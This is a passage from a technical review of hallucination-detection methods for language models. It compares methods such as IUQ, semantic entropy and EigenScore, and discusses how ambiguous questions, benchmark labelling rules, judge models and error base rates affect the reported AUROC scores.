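Across six models, the average AUROC on biographies was 0.864 for IUQ, 0.841 for closeness and 0.833 for the support count. On LongFact, it was 0.740, 0.714 and 0.723. Fan and colleagues attribute IUQ's gain to models inventing claims that fit what they have already written. To test this, they compared the answers with the claims that came after each claim instead of those before it. This version still scored 0.846 on biographies, so over 40% of the gain over the support count doesn't depend on the order of the claims. The published formula is also hard to reconcile with the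 description, because it multiplies the penalty by the support count, which would make better-supported claims look more uncertain.

Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses 47.3% more tokens than the closeness method, but their total for the closeness method includes the tokens used to check claims against Wikipedia, which a deployed system wouldn't do. Without that step, the increase is about 81%. If the model gives the same false answer when asked directly, as with pi, there is no contradiction for IUQ to detect.

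### Questions with more than one meaning

Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Suppose two cities each have a Harbour Museum, one founded in 1962 and the other in 1998. A model is asked ten times when "the Harbour Museum" was founded, and it gives each year five times. The semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as if there were only one museum and the model were guessing between the two years.

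Naming the city in the question separates the two cases. If Z is the intended meaning of the question and A is the answer, the total entropy splits into

H(A) = H(A | Z) + I(A; Z).

H(A | Z) is the average entropy that remains once the meaning is fixed, and I(A; Z) is the part due to ambiguity. If the model always answers 1962 for one city and 1998 for the other, the remaining entropy is 0 and all of the 0.69 comes from ambiguity. If it still splits evenly between the two years for each city, all of the 0.69 comes from lack of knowledge. The calculation requires a list of possible meanings, and a language model that writes the list may miss one.

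Rewording a question can blur this distinction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewording may reduce repeated errors partly by making questions less ambiguous. But if the reworded question refers to the other museum, a correct answer to the original question looks inconsistent.

Graphs don't solve the problem either. If a question could refer to two museums, a claim-response graph may split into two groups of claims, one about each museum. A model that is guessing a person's profession can produce the same pattern, with one group of claims about an architect and another about an engineer. The groups show where to ask for clarification, but not whether the split comes from an ambiguous question or from the model guessing.

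### What the labels measure

Omissions cause problems in the tests as well as in the methods. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two rules for deciding that an answer is wrong. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is wrong if the reference doesn't support every part of it. Under factual correctness, it is wrong only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. A correct answer with a true detail missing from the reference is therefore wrong under the first rule but not the second.

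A person labelled 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, and language models judged the same answers. Of the 499 answers that the person accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 when prompted to judge faithfulness and 76 when prompted to judge correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 84 and 54, respectively. Using more capable judges doesn't remove the problem, because two of them can interpret the same prompt very differently. In a separate test, removing the extra details from answers reduced the share of correct answers rejected under a faithfulness prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%.

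Valjakka and colleagues studied short answers, but labels for long answers usually come from the same kind of check, against a Wikipedia article. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true and appear in every sample, while another 20 true claims and 20 false ones appear in one sample each. The support count can't separate the rare true claims from the false ones, so its AUROC is 0.875. If the article leaves out the 20 rare true claims and the judge marks them false, the AUROC rises to 1. The test then rewards the support count for scoring rare true claims as low as false ones, and it favours scores that penalize claims missing from other samples over scores based on contradictions.

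GPT-4o could label claims in the biographies that Fan and colleagues used as "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information", but the published labels include only the first two. How the claims in the third group were handled could affect the results considerably.

Better labels can also change which method scores highest. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same detectors against two sets of labels, one based on ROUGE-L overlap above 0.3 and one from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows AUROC averaged over three sets of short questions. EigenScore measures how spread out the samples' hidden states are.

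| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

For both models, EigenScore beats semantic entropy with ROUGE-L labels but loses to it with the other labels. One reason is that ROUGE-L penalizes long answers even when they are correct, and EigenScore correlates strongly with length.

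The most quoted figure, a maximum drop of 45.9%, is for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues got this percentage by dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31.5%, which is still large.

They also found that the average length of the sampled answers was a surprisingly good detector. With worked examples in the prompt, it reached 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. The comparison didn't include any graph methods, so it doesn't show whether they outperform answer length. But length is a sensible baseline for them too, because longer answers produce more claims and larger graphs.

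GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes as a judge. Its agreement with human labels on 200 answers was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues chose many of these answers because the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary data.

### What the test sets leave out

Tests of how well a method judges single claims usually use claims that the method itself extracted. Sawczyn and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o label the triples that their system had extracted. Such a test can't penalize a method for errors that its extractor missed, and it can credit the method for flagging a false claim that the extractor created by misreading the response. A fairer test would have people mark the errors in the original text and then check how many each method finds.

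The choice of subjects is narrow too. Most studies of long answers use biographies, because Wikipedia makes them easy to check. LongFact covers more topics, but Fan and colleagues selected 50 of its prompts by hand, all about subjects with their own Wikipedia article. Training data probably includes a lot about these subjects. A report on a company's internal documents or a recent legal case could produce very different patterns of agreement.

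A high error rate in the test data can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. On the GPT-3 biographies, where about 68% of the extracted facts were false, the judged-text variant of FactSelfCheck caught 95% of the false facts and flagged 47% of the true ones, so about 81% of the facts it flagged were false. If a better model got only 10% of its facts wrong and the detector kept the same two rates, fewer than one in five flagged facts would be false.

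The two rates may not stay the same, because newer models probably make different errors. GPT-3 wrote the biographies in WikiBio, and the largest models in Tan and colleagues' scaling results date from 2024. If repeated errors make up a growing share of errors, tests on older models overstate how many errors sampling can find in current ones. Fan and colleagues' results fit this concern. On biographies, the support count had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.90 for five open models but only 0.73 for GPT-4o, whose separate answers contradicted its claims least often. IUQ raised GPT-4o's AUROC to 0.75, about the same as closeness.
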